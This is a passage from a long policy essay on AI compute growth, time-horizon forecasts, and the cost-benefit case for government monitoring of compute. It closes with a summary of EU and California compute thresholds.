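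Known plans suggest some slowing at the largest sites. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, compared with 1.5 million at Colossus 2 now. That increase over 14 months would mean doubling about every eleven months, whereas the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. However, a company that builds as fast as xAI could take the record with a site it hasn't started.

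Larger expansions also take longer to prepare. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from 2025, estimates the delay between planning a project and putting the resulting model into use:

| Investment in compute | What the developer has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About half a year |
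| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $300 billion | Have a new advanced chip factory built | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the length of a project. Investors are unsure of the returns, so they prefer to expand in stages and see what one stage earns before they pay for the next. Longer projects slow growth by delaying that evidence.

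Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and that this stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but longer lead times would move that to about 2035. A simple calculation gives a similar delay. Growing 2.2-fold is about a third of the way to growing tenfold on a log scale, so if each tenfold increase adds a year to lead times, each 2.2-fold increase adds about a third of a year. The first five 2.2-fold increases would then take roughly 1.3, 1.7, 2.0, 2.4 and 2.7 years instead of one year each, or ten years in total instead of five.

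This slowdown has not appeared yet. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and Anthropic's spending has grown even faster. One reason is that AI companies can use capacity that somebody else has already built. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which required no new construction. Several firms are also building data centres for Anthropic at the same time, on sites where they had already secured power. The lead-time argument is therefore weaker for one fast-growing company than for the whole industry, because renting existing capacity doesn't add to the industry's total.

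### A larger share of the world's chips

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. In an Epoch AI scenario, they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock of AI compute triples, so their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. The world's stock has recently grown only 2.6-fold a year, and at that rate they would reach 80% in just over three years.

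After that, the leading developers could keep quadrupling their compute each year only if the world's supply grew almost as fast. With chip performance per dollar improving 1.49-fold a year, capital spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $19 trillion in 2030, or roughly a sixth of the world's current output. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise, growth in the leading developers' compute must slow towards that of the world's supply, probably around the end of the decade. Their compute would still grow, because even flat spending adds chips every year and the chips keep improving.

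### Training runs that last too long

The lengthening of training runs, which has supplied about a third of the growth in training compute, will stop even if chips are plentiful. For a developer with a fixed deadline, an earlier start gives more computing time but means using older methods and chips. If methods and chips together improve at a continuous rate *r*, the effective compute of a run lasting ℓ years is proportional to:

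ℓ × e^(−rℓ)

This is greatest when ℓ = 1/*r*. Epoch AI estimates that methods improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold, so *r* is the natural logarithm of 3 × 1.35, or 1.40. The best length is therefore 0.71 years, or about 8.6 months. Runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and on that trend they would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

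If research sped up enough to improve methods ninefold a year, the best length for a training run would fall below five months. Faster algorithmic progress would therefore mean that the largest runs use less compute, unless developers used more chips for each.

Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, but it would have grown about 3.6-fold if training runs had not become longer. If runs stopped lengthening and leading developers stopped gaining a larger share of the world's chips, growth would fall to about 2.5-fold a year, the current growth in new chip supply, unless developers used a larger part of their chips for single runs. That would nearly halve the growth rate. Because growth compounds, half the rate of fivefold growth is 2.2-fold a year (the square root of five), at which compute would take two years to grow fivefold instead of one.

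### A model of the delay

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what such a slowdown would do to METR's time horizon. They start with the equation

Y = F(A × C)

where Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute and A is the gain from better algorithms. A × C is therefore effective compute, and F is whatever function turns it into a time horizon. They assume only that F is smooth. A second equation describes algorithmic progress:

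growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

This is the economists' equation for research again, with experiment compute, E, as the only form of research effort. β means the same as before, and the new exponent, λ, sets how much progress extra experiments bring.

The first equation implies that

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. The second equation determines the growth of A. If experiment compute rises steadily, algorithms improve faster until the growing difficulty of new ideas cancels the benefit of further experiments, and from then on A grows λ/β times as fast as E. At recent growth rates, this adjustment takes only months. If training and experiment compute also stay in the same proportion, then

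growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Between 2019 and 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's compute for training and experiments also grew at a roughly constant rate. Both can be true only if γ was constant too. F is then a power law, meaning that each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. If this continues, the time horizon's growth rate will be proportional to compute's, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

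Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite a separate estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, using ten times as much training compute without changing methods would make the horizon 2.8 times as long. If all compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon doubles about every 6.8 months, close to the pace METR had measured.

To check that γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two model families whose different sizes were trained with nearly the same methods. They plotted the logarithm of the time horizon against the logarithm of training compute and fitted lines with a single shared slope. The fit explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. The trend flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the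 same amount of text, which wastes compute on the largest. Replacing each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have produced the same prediction error raised the share explained to 94.9%.

The lines fit reasonably well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this decisive, because they had only two model families and inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks. The check also covers only the first equation, since comparing models trained with the same methods can't show whether better methods come from more experiments or from more researchers.

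### What happens if compute growth halves

The table applies the model to METR's latest figure, a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026. It shows when the horizon would reach a working month (167 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours) at METR's older doubling time of seven months and at its recent one of 3.6 months.

| Horizon and doubling time | Compute growth continues | Growth rate halves now |
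|---|---|---|
| One month, doubling every 7 months | Mid-2028 | End of 2029 |
| One year, doubling every 7 months | Mid-2030 | Early 2034 |
| One month, doubling every 3.6 months | Autumn 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| One year, doubling every 3.6 months | Autumn 2028 | Summer 2030 |

If the growth rate halved now, every wait would double. If it halved two years from now, the one-month dates in the middle column and the faster one-year date would not change, but the slower one-year date would move from mid-2030 to early 2032. Limits that take effect around 2029 would therefore do little to prevent early arrival, though they could considerably delay milestones that AI had not reached by then.

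The link between compute and algorithms makes the delay much longer. In the earlier calculation, with compute growing fivefold a year and algorithms improving threefold, the wait for 10³⁰ FLOP of effective compute was 2.8 years. Halving the growth rate of compute alone extends the wait to 4.0 years. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion, the wait becomes 5.6 years, so a forecaster who ignores the link would miss more than half of the delay.

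Whitfill and colleagues based their own projection on OpenAI's internal forecasts of its spending, under which compute grows at nearly its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. In this projection, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success seven years later than the simple trend suggests. When they let γ fall as compute grows, as the levelling-off in their data might suggest, the delay to a one-week horizon increased from two years to seven.

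The 2033 date already looks too late. The projection started from the seven-month trend, but horizons have since grown much faster. Even if they doubled only every seven months from now on, they would reach a working month around mid-2028, about when the projected slowdown begins. The estimate of how much a given slowdown delays later milestones could still be right.

### Whether research labour is the constraint

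The result depends mainly on the assumption that experiment compute limits algorithmic progress and research labour does not. This assumption rules out a software-driven intelligence explosion, because extra researchers, human or AI, would not speed up progress without more chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, considers the objection that a lack of compute would prevent such an explosion and finds it unconvincing.

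Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to their model, giving labour a weight of 0.67 and compute 0.33. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute reduced the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. Ordinary hiring therefore changes their result only slightly, but AI labour could grow much faster than any company's staff.

METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, which makes the company a useful test of both models. In the compute-only model, this could happen only if growth in experiment compute sped up on its own. In the version with labour, more research labour could also cause it, but if compute grows fourfold a year, effective research labour would have to grow about 45-fold every year to keep progress at twice its former speed. A single tenfold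 gain in labour would speed progress up for a while, but would eventually less than double the time horizon. So either AI is adding research labour at an extraordinary rate, or the speed-up is partly temporary, or the equation gives labour too little weight.

Factors the model leaves out may also have contributed. Anthropic attributes an earlier jump in capability, with its Mythos model, partly to research advances that people made without significant help from AI (*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*). Time horizons have grown faster since 2024 without faster growth in compute. The essay *METR time horizons now 10x year* calculates that even if this faster growth lasted only two years, it would leave horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have, or about two years of extra progress. A slowdown in compute would not undo that gain.

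The ratio between growth in compute and growth in capability can therefore change, and dates calculated from a fixed ratio may be years too late. But Anthropic's progress sped up while its spending on compute was still growing about fourfold a year, so its example can't show how much of the delay AI researchers would prevent if that growth slowed.

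## Why uncertainty about dates can be a reason to monitor now

The case for monitoring now, while the arrival date of transformative AI is uncertain, is that a government can't safely assume either that better evidence will come in time or that it could set up monitoring quickly once the evidence came. If it could assume either, waiting would make sense. The strength of this case depends mainly on how likely transformative AI is to arrive in the years that an early start would cover.

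### Measuring before the need is clear

Governments use regular data on inflation to manage the economy and on traffic to plan roads. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, pointed out that governments had nothing similar for AI and learned about it mainly by convening experts, which was too slow and haphazard for a technology that kept surprising them.

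Whittlestone and Clark define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as doing so repeatedly. Counting a country's AI chips every quarter is monitoring, and it can show that growth has doubled, which a single measurement cannot. They wanted governments to do the core of this work themselves, so that officials would learn the subject, tailor the data to their own decisions and reuse the same tools as questions changed.

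Besides compute, their list included biased systems, benchmark scores and the spread of AI through each industry. But they thought that inputs such as compute might give earlier warning than performance does. If a company is using unusually large amounts of compute to train language models, officials can guess that a highly capable system is coming.

They predicted that without public monitoring, officials would know less and less compared with companies, lawmakers would rush legislation after unpleasant surprises, and private interests would pay for measurements that suited them. The last prediction has come partly true. The most detailed evidence on the pace of AI research comes from METR's study of Anthropic. METR is independent and criticised the company, so the study was hardly made to suit Anthropic. But Anthropic invited the study and had the right to redact the published text, so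 it decided how much of the evidence the public could see.

In 2021 Whittlestone and Clark did not want governments to seek privileged access to companies' internal information. Recent proposals go further. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, and for whistleblower protection, because a company could otherwise train a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed.

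Whittlestone and Clark's proposal would make sense even if transformative AI never came. *Radical Optionality*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), directly ties the need for public capacity to transformative AI. It assumes a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years and deep uncertainty about what such systems will do. It also assumes that governments will inevitably have to oversee these systems to some degree, and that the institutions to do so will take years to build. The case for monitoring alone doesn't require assuming that oversight is inevitable.

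*Radical Optionality* doesn't defend its assumption about the ten years. The best general defence is that transformative AI could arrive early by several routes: continued growth in compute, AI's own earnings paying for more chips, AI doing much of the research, or a new method that needs far less compute. A sceptic has to doubt all of these, but listing plausible routes doesn't show how likely an early arrival is. If each route has a 5% chance of succeeding by 2035, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 19% if they are independent, but only 5% if they all succeed or fail together. The routes share some obstacles, so the chance is probably between those two figures.

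Even a chance at the low end of that range is hard to justify ignoring. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor carries on as usual because experts also find it credible that it won't. Ord expects ministers to treat AI timelines the same way, choosing whichever credible date suits them. He also thinks the uncertainty will probably last until transformative AI is upon us, when there will be time only for hasty responses.

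### A small model of the choice

Suppose monitoring takes L years to build and costs C a year. A government that starts one year later moves the whole programme back by a year. It saves C, and the only protection it gives up is for the year that begins L years from now. Three more quantities determine whether that is a good bargain:

- *h* is the probability that transformative AI arrives in that year.
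- D is the loss if it arrives and nobody has been monitoring.
- *r* is the share of that loss that monitoring would avert.

The government should start now if

h × r × D > C

Ord gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, or roughly 4% a year. If monitoring would avert a tenth of the loss D, its expected benefit is 0.04 × 0.10 × D a year, which exceeds the annual cost C only if D is more than 250 × C. For a hypothetical programme costing $50 million a year, the loss would have to exceed $12.5 billion, which is about what the world economy produces in an hour.

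The case is harder to make than this suggests, because *r* is the hardest of these numbers to justify. Data prevent losses only if somebody acts on them, so *r* is the product of three factors: the chance that the data reveal the danger, the chance that somebody then acts, and the share of the loss that the action prevents. If these are 50%, 40% and 50%, *r* is 10%. If the chance of action is only 4%, *r* falls to 1% and D must exceed 2,500 × C.

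Everyday benefits make monitoring easier to justify. Whittlestone and Clark describe how NIST, the American standards agency, tested more than a hundred face-recognition systems after a research project found in 2018 that commercial face-analysis systems worked unevenly across genders and skin types. Tests like these are useful whatever happens to timelines. If the everyday value of monitoring covers half its cost, the loss needed to justify it halves. If it covers the whole cost, the government can start monitoring without any view about transformative AI.

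### Why the median doesn't settle it

Suppose monitoring takes three years to build, so a programme started at the beginning of 2027 is ready for 2030. Two hypothetical forecasters both give a 50% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2045, with the probability spread evenly within each period. Monitoring averts a tenth of the loss, and the loss is 1,000 times the yearly cost of monitoring.

| | Spread-out timeline | Late timeline |
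|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival in 2027–2036 | 30% | 2% |
| Chance of arrival in 2037–2045 | 20% | 48% |
| Chance of arrival in 2030 (*h*) | 3% | 0.2% |
| Expected loss averted by starting now | 3 × C | 0.2 × C |
| Best time to start | Now | 2034 |

For the forecaster with the late timeline, the chance of arrival from 2037 is about 5% a year. That is enough to justify the cost of monitoring, so this forecaster should start the programme in 2034. The forecasters agree about the median, the loss and the usefulness of monitoring, but they should start seven years apart.

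Published timelines differ less than this. The table below gives the loss that would justify starting now, still assuming three years to build and an *r* of 10%. The first three rows are rough because they use averages over several years and concern different milestones. The last row is hypothetical.

| Timeline | Chance of arrival in 2030 | Loss needed |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, for AGI | about 1.5% | 670 × C |
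| Ord, for transformative AI | about 4% | 250 × C |
| Daniel Kokotajlo in early 2026, for AI as good as top experts at nearly everything | about 9% | 110 × C |
| Someone who gives a 93% chance of arrival before 2030 | 3% | 330 × C |

The person in the last row expects AI soonest but has less reason to start now than Kokotajlo did, because starting now helps no more than starting next year if AI arrives before the programme is ready. Even on the spread-out timeline, there is a 9% chance that AI arrives in the first three years.

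Lifland and colleagues put the chance of AI that beats top experts arriving before 2028 at 35–65%, and a three-year programme would miss it. Anyone who shares that forecast should prefer cruder monitoring that can start sooner. Suppose such AI has a 50% chance of arriving in 2027, spread evenly over the year, and a team could begin basic monitoring by July that would avert 2% of the loss, D. There is a 25% chance that the AI arrives in the second half of the year, so the monitoring would avert 0.5% of D in expectation (0.25 × 0.02) by the end of 2027. That is slightly more than the 0.4% that the full programme averts in a year on Ord's timeline.

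The smallest version of Whittlestone and Clark's proposal would suit this purpose because it gives extra money to teams in existing agencies that already do similar work. The full programme would still be worth building in case AI takes longer. Similarly, thezvi argues that any plan for AI should not depend on having time beyond 2027, but should still work if 2027 passes without the crucial events.

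Slow projects have better odds under Ord's timeline, where a programme that takes five years still has about an 80% chance of being ready in time. For this reason, Ord wants governments to hedge more against early arrival but worries that people who already work on AI risk may be planning too heavily around it.

The model also treats *r* as the same whenever AI arrives, which is unlikely. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) distinguishes how likely a scenario is from how much good someone could do if it happened. If AI arrives soon, each contribution may count for more because fewer people will have prepared, but if it arrives later, there will be more money, more trained people and a better understanding of the problem. Forethought's rough conclusion is that efforts to prevent an AI takeover do most good if AI research becomes fully automated in two to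 ten years. A monitoring programme that was ready in 2030 would start within that range, though Forethought's estimate covers only takeover risk and doesn't address monitoring.

### What a year of waiting could teach

Governments that wait might learn what to measure. This is a serious objection to monitoring now, because a small improvement in monitoring would benefit every later year. With *h* at 4% and *r* at 10%, waiting a year gives up 0.4% of D. If there is an 80% chance that AI arrives after that year, and waiting raised *r* to just above 10.5%, the improvement would be worth more than the lost protection, even before counting the money saved.

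Recent events support the objection. An agency set up in 2021 to track the largest training runs would have missed the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, since METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible. Three weeks after METR's report, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that the compute used for research explained much of it. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

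software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles the effective labour of a company's researchers and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by a factor of 1.46. If the company also doubles its research compute to make full use of that labour, progress becomes twice as fast. Tadepalli thinks a company would have a strong incentive to do so, and that accounting for this would lower AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. If he is right, monitors should count research compute separately from the final training run, which few people were recommending in 2021.

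However, METR and Tadepalli learned this by examining data, and they would have learned much less from another year without it. A small monitoring team that starts now can change what it measures as it learns, so the objection is much weaker against such a team than against a law that fixes one number for a decade.

Some of the record is also hard to recover later. Researchers can estimate the compute of old public models from published details, but they can't usually reconstruct what happened inside a company. METR could compare Anthropic's recent progress with its earlier progress partly because the company had records of models it never released, including one from 2022. A government that begins monitoring in 2030 will depend on whatever records companies have chosen to keep.

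### When data are worth having

Economists measure the value of information by how much it improves people's decisions. By this measure, information has no value if no possible result would change what anyone does.

Suppose a ministry could spend $10 million on emergency preparations that would prevent $60 million of losses if transformative AI arrived within five years. If the ministry thinks this has a 20% chance of happening, it should prepare unless it can get further data, because the expected benefit of $12 million exceeds the cost by $2 million.

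Suppose the ministry now gets a monitoring report whose result is either "fast" or "slow". The result is "fast" 80% of the time if AI is going to arrive early, and 30% of the time otherwise.

| Report | How often | Chance of early arrival | Expected benefit of preparing | Best choice | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 40% | 40% | $24 million | Prepare | $14 million |
| Slow | 60% | 7% | $4 million | Don't prepare | 0 |

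The ministry now gains $5.6 million on average (40% of $14 million) instead of $2 million, so the report is worth $3.6 million. If the preparations cost only $3 million, the ministry should make them regardless of the report's findings, and the report would be worth nothing. Cheap precautions that make sense on every timeline therefore shouldn't wait for monitoring. The report would also be worth nothing if the minister had already decided not to prepare.

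Whittlestone and Clark thought the proposal would most naturally fail if a government funded a measurement body with weak links to the rest of government, and nobody used its data because it wasn't relevant to policymakers' questions. They advised starting with small pilots, each for a department with a known need.

METR's study is a partial test of whether better data change anything. It led Lifland and all his colleagues to shorten their timelines sharply and call for an industry-wide pause. thezvi thought many such revisions were months overdue, because the companies had already described how fast their research was going. If so, the study's value came largely from outsiders checking the companies' claims. The test is only partial because changing a forecast doesn't by itself avert any loss.

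Setting a threshold in advance is one way to turn a measurement into a decision, but it can be hard to tell whether the threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's warning threshold, for example, is a doubling of the pace of progress. METR could say only that it was plausible the July models had crossed it, and its estimates range from well below the threshold to well above it. Several thresholds, each with a modest response, would be easier to use than a single threshold with a drastic response, because a mistake about whether one had been crossed would do less harm.

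### Small probabilities and enormous losses

A formula that multiplies probabilities by losses can justify almost anything. If the chance of arrival is one in a million, the share of the loss averted is one in a thousand, and the loss D is 10,000 times the world's yearly output, the formula still justifies spending about a billion dollars a year. Counting every future life lost to extinction can make D even larger.

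The argument for monitoring doesn't depend on extinction or a tiny probability, and it still holds if D is capped. Suppose the cap is 1% of one year's world output, or about $1.1 trillion. With *h* at 4% and *r* at 10%, monitoring would be worth around $4.5 billion a year, about 90 times the cost of the hypothetical programme.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a deeper objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight Institute. Insurers can price car insurance because they have records of many similar accidents, and poker players can calculate odds because they know the rules. There are no such records or known rules for AI catastrophes, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard estimates of their probability as personal judgments, which vary by orders of magnitude. The consequences of policies are just as uncertain, and a policy meant to reduce risk might increase it.

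They are right that nobody should read $4.5 billion as an estimate of what monitoring is worth. The model is more useful for finding how likely arrival must be for monitoring to be worth its cost. With the loss limited to $1.1 trillion and *r* at 10%, the hypothetical programme pays for itself if the chance of arrival in the relevant year is above about 0.04%. People who distrust a forecast of 4% may still be willing to say whether the chance is above or below 0.04%. The model is much less useful if monitoring might do harm, because *r* could then be negative.

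### False alarms

Most alarms from even a good warning system would be false. Suppose the system sounds an alarm in 80% of the years when transformative AI is about to arrive and in 10% of all other years. If transformative AI has a 4% chance of arriving in any given year, then each year has a 3.2% chance of a true alarm and a 9.6% chance of a false one. Three in four alarms would be false, and the public might start ignoring them before a true one came.

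Dates are especially likely to damage trust because forecasters revise them often. In December 2025 the new model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model had, and the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again during 2026. These revisions were honest responses to evidence, and the group had said it would revise in both directions, but a ministry that had announced each date to the public would still have found the changes hard to explain.

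Ord expects some of this damage in 2027 because many news outlets reported the *AI 2027* scenario, an illustration of an early arrival, as a prediction. He writes that academics may name a year as a median, but most people take it as the date after which they may complain that nothing has happened. If Naam is right that real-world work lags ever further behind the forecasts, there could be many such complaints.

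A monitoring body can avoid much of this by publishing quantities instead of predicted dates. A report that the world's AI chip capacity grew 2.6-fold last year remains true even if 2027 is uneventful. The body should also avoid using a predicted year to justify its budget. The case for monitoring rests on a probability spread over many years, so one quiet year barely weakens it.

Officials may still feel foolish if they build a monitoring programme and transformative AI doesn't arrive for decades. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord says a common mistake is choosing the plan with the least regret instead of the one with the most impact. Monitoring can be a good decision even if transformative AI arrives late, just as buying fire insurance can be a good decision for someone who never has a fire.

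### Data that could feed a race

Published data might encourage the race that monitoring is supposed to make safer. A government that learns how many chips a rival has may decide to buy more. *The Closing Window* recommends that governments track AI progress in other countries, partly to judge the level of risk worldwide, but the same figures could alarm a defence ministry.

Anthropic's redactions to METR's study are a recent example. In a statement printed by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish argued that helping rivals go faster would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He called the decision a trade-off and said the company was still weighing the pros and cons. Because Anthropic also had a commercial reason for secrecy, outsiders can't tell how much of the redaction was necessary for safety.

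The arrangement between METR and Anthropic still suggests a partial answer. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also listed the important kinds of evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers learned that progress had roughly doubled, but not how to reproduce the gain. A government could similarly publish totals and keep each company's details confidential.

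Publishing measurements is safer for compute than for research methods. A rival can learn little about how to train a better model from the number of chips in a data centre, and researchers already publish many such estimates. But even if methods stay secret, news that one company is progressing twice as fast as before may be enough to make others hurry. Withholding that news as well would leave the public and most lawmakers uninformed, which would defeat much of the purpose of monitoring.

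### From measuring to making rules

Monitoring could also help the companies that already lead. If reporting costs every developer $2 million a year, that is 4% of the budget of a firm that spends $50 million, but only 0.004% of the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. The greater worry is that once officials have a list of the largest developers, they may start to license them, and licences tend to protect the companies that hold them from competition.

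Narayanan and Kapoor argue against nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. They say such policies reduce competition and leave many products dependent on the same few models, so one flaw can affect all of them. They compare this with the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. They also fear that only the leading companies' own staff would have the access needed for safety research.

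The smallest firms could escape most of the burden if reporting applied only to very large users of compute. A lack of public monitoring could also favour incumbents. Whittlestone and Clark warned that if governments didn't help to set standards for testing AI, the industry would set them and end up assessing its own work. Officials who know little about AI have to rely on the best-informed companies. Measurement could still lead to bad rules. To reassure small developers, a government could keep the body that collects data separate from any that issues licences.

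Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a normal technology that will spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they have since set out the downsides of extraordinary government measures. The blogger Stephen Downes, who doesn't really agree with them, quotes their main objections, which are that such measures tend to restrict people because of harms that haven't happened yet, limit the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypass the normal process of government. Mandatory reporting places a small burden of this kind on firms that have harmed nobody, while publishing a count of data centres from public records places almost none.

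Their alternative is resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. They favour policies that help whatever AI turns out to be, including early-warning systems, transparency from developers of high-stakes AI, technical expertise in government and protection for whistleblowers. They also want governments to treat gathering evidence as a goal in its own right. People who fear early arrival want many of the same policies. *AI National Security Scenarios*, for instance, recommends that governments assess the most challenging scenarios immediately because timelines may be short.

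The agreement doesn't extend to monitoring compute. Narayanan and Kapoor think tracking the data centres where companies train models will become less practical as training gets cheaper. They would rather governments monitored how people use AI and where it fails, and they are struck by how little anyone knows about how criminals and other attackers use it.

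## What compute monitoring can observe and what it misses

Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about tracking compute depend partly on how much outsiders can see, which varies by stage, from chip production to chip use inside an AI company. Researchers can estimate chip sales and new data centres fairly well, and often early. They usually estimate training runs only after the models are released, and they see very little of how a company divides its chips between research and customers.

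### Why compute is easier to observe than data or ideas

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compare compute with the other things a developer needs, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. They credit compute with four useful properties:

- It is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and a building that draws a great deal of power.
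- It is quantifiable, because anyone can count chips and look up how fast they run.
- It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it.
- Its supply is concentrated. TSMC of Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

Data and algorithms are much harder to track than compute because people can copy them very easily. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Researchers are easier to find than algorithms, but their skill is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit how closely a government may watch them. A finished model is also hard to trace once someone has copied it, because a single copy runs on relatively few chips.

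A body that only measures compute needs it to be detectable and quantifiable, and a concentrated supply makes both easier. It doesn't need the fourth property, excludability, which matters to a government that wants to deny somebody chips. Sastry and colleagues treat monitoring as one use of compute, alongside steering it towards favoured projects and enforcing rules. When their paper came out, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, the chips most developers trained on. Developers now also use Google's TPUs in large numbers, so observers have more chip designers to follow.

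### From the chip factory to the laboratory

Publicly traded chip companies report their revenue every quarter, so outsiders can estimate within a few months how many AI chips have been bought worldwide, often before the buyers have put them all to use. The slowdown after the 2023 boom showed up in Epoch AI's quarterly series long before it appeared in the total stock of chips.

Finding out who ends up with the chips is harder. Buyers rent them out or resell them, and smugglers have tried to get them past American export controls into China. Sastry and colleagues describe an international registry as one remedy. Each chip would carry a unique identifier, everyone who made or sold one would report the transfer, and auditors could look for missing chips. Nobody has settled how to mark the chips cheaply without damaging them. But advanced chips are so difficult to make that a smuggler could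 hardly avoid the registry by building a secret factory. The registry could also exclude almost everyone's computers, because data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of advanced chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips in 2022.

Construction gives outsiders the most warning, since a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. At 40% utilisation, the chips that Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have by January 2028 could perform about 3.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in eight and a half months. Outsiders can therefore tell now, nearly two years ahead, that by autumn 2028 one site could have finished a training run more than 60 times the size of Grok 4's.

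That is an estimate of what Meta could do, and what it will do may be very different. Colossus 2 could already handle a far larger training run than Grok 4's, but outsiders don't know of any such run. Most large data centres hold ordinary computers, so a satellite image of a big building with heavy cooling doesn't establish that it contains AI chips. A determined government could also put a data centre underground, though Sastry and colleagues expected this to cost much more and knew of no AI supercomputer hidden that way.

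Only the developer knows exactly how much compute a training run uses, but a cloud company that rents out the chips can calculate an upper limit because it bills by the chip-hour. If a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days, the chips could perform at most 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at their peak 16-bit speed. The company can therefore rule out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on those chips, but not one of 10²⁵ FLOP, which would require about 40% utilisation.

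The bill also doesn't show whether the customer trained a model or merely ran one. Sastry and colleagues suggest looking at network traffic, because chips that serve customers constantly exchange data with the internet, whereas chips that train a model usually read data stored on site. AI agents that work for a company's own researchers would make this difference less clear, since they run a finished model without serving any customer. A more ambitious idea is for chips to sign a cryptographic log of their work, which the developer could later show to an inspector. Such methods still need much more research. If the developer owns its chips, there is no cloud company to report how they are used, so officials have to rely on the developer's own account.

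| Stage | Who sees it best | When outsiders can see it | What they can't see well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales | Chip makers, chip designers and their largest customers | Within months of the sale | Who uses the chips in the end |
| Data-centre construction | Owners, builders and power companies | One to two years before the site opens | What the computers inside will do |
| Training runs | The developer and any cloud company it rents from | Usually when the model comes out, or later | The exact size, which estimates may miss by a factor of 3 to 31 |
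| Use inside AI companies | The developer | Rarely, through audits, leaks or voluntary reports | Most of it |

### Which laws use compute, and for what

A legal duty to report could replace some of this estimation, but existing laws mostly use compute to decide which developers have duties.

According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The Commission can also classify a smaller model this way because of what it can do. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report incidents and protect the model against hackers, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. It also has the duties that apply to every general-purpose model, such as drawing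 up technical documentation. The Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train.

California set its compute threshold at ten times the EU's. The California Legislature's *SB 53*, enacted in 2025, covers "frontier models", which the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists the main ones, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks and reporting certain safety incidents.

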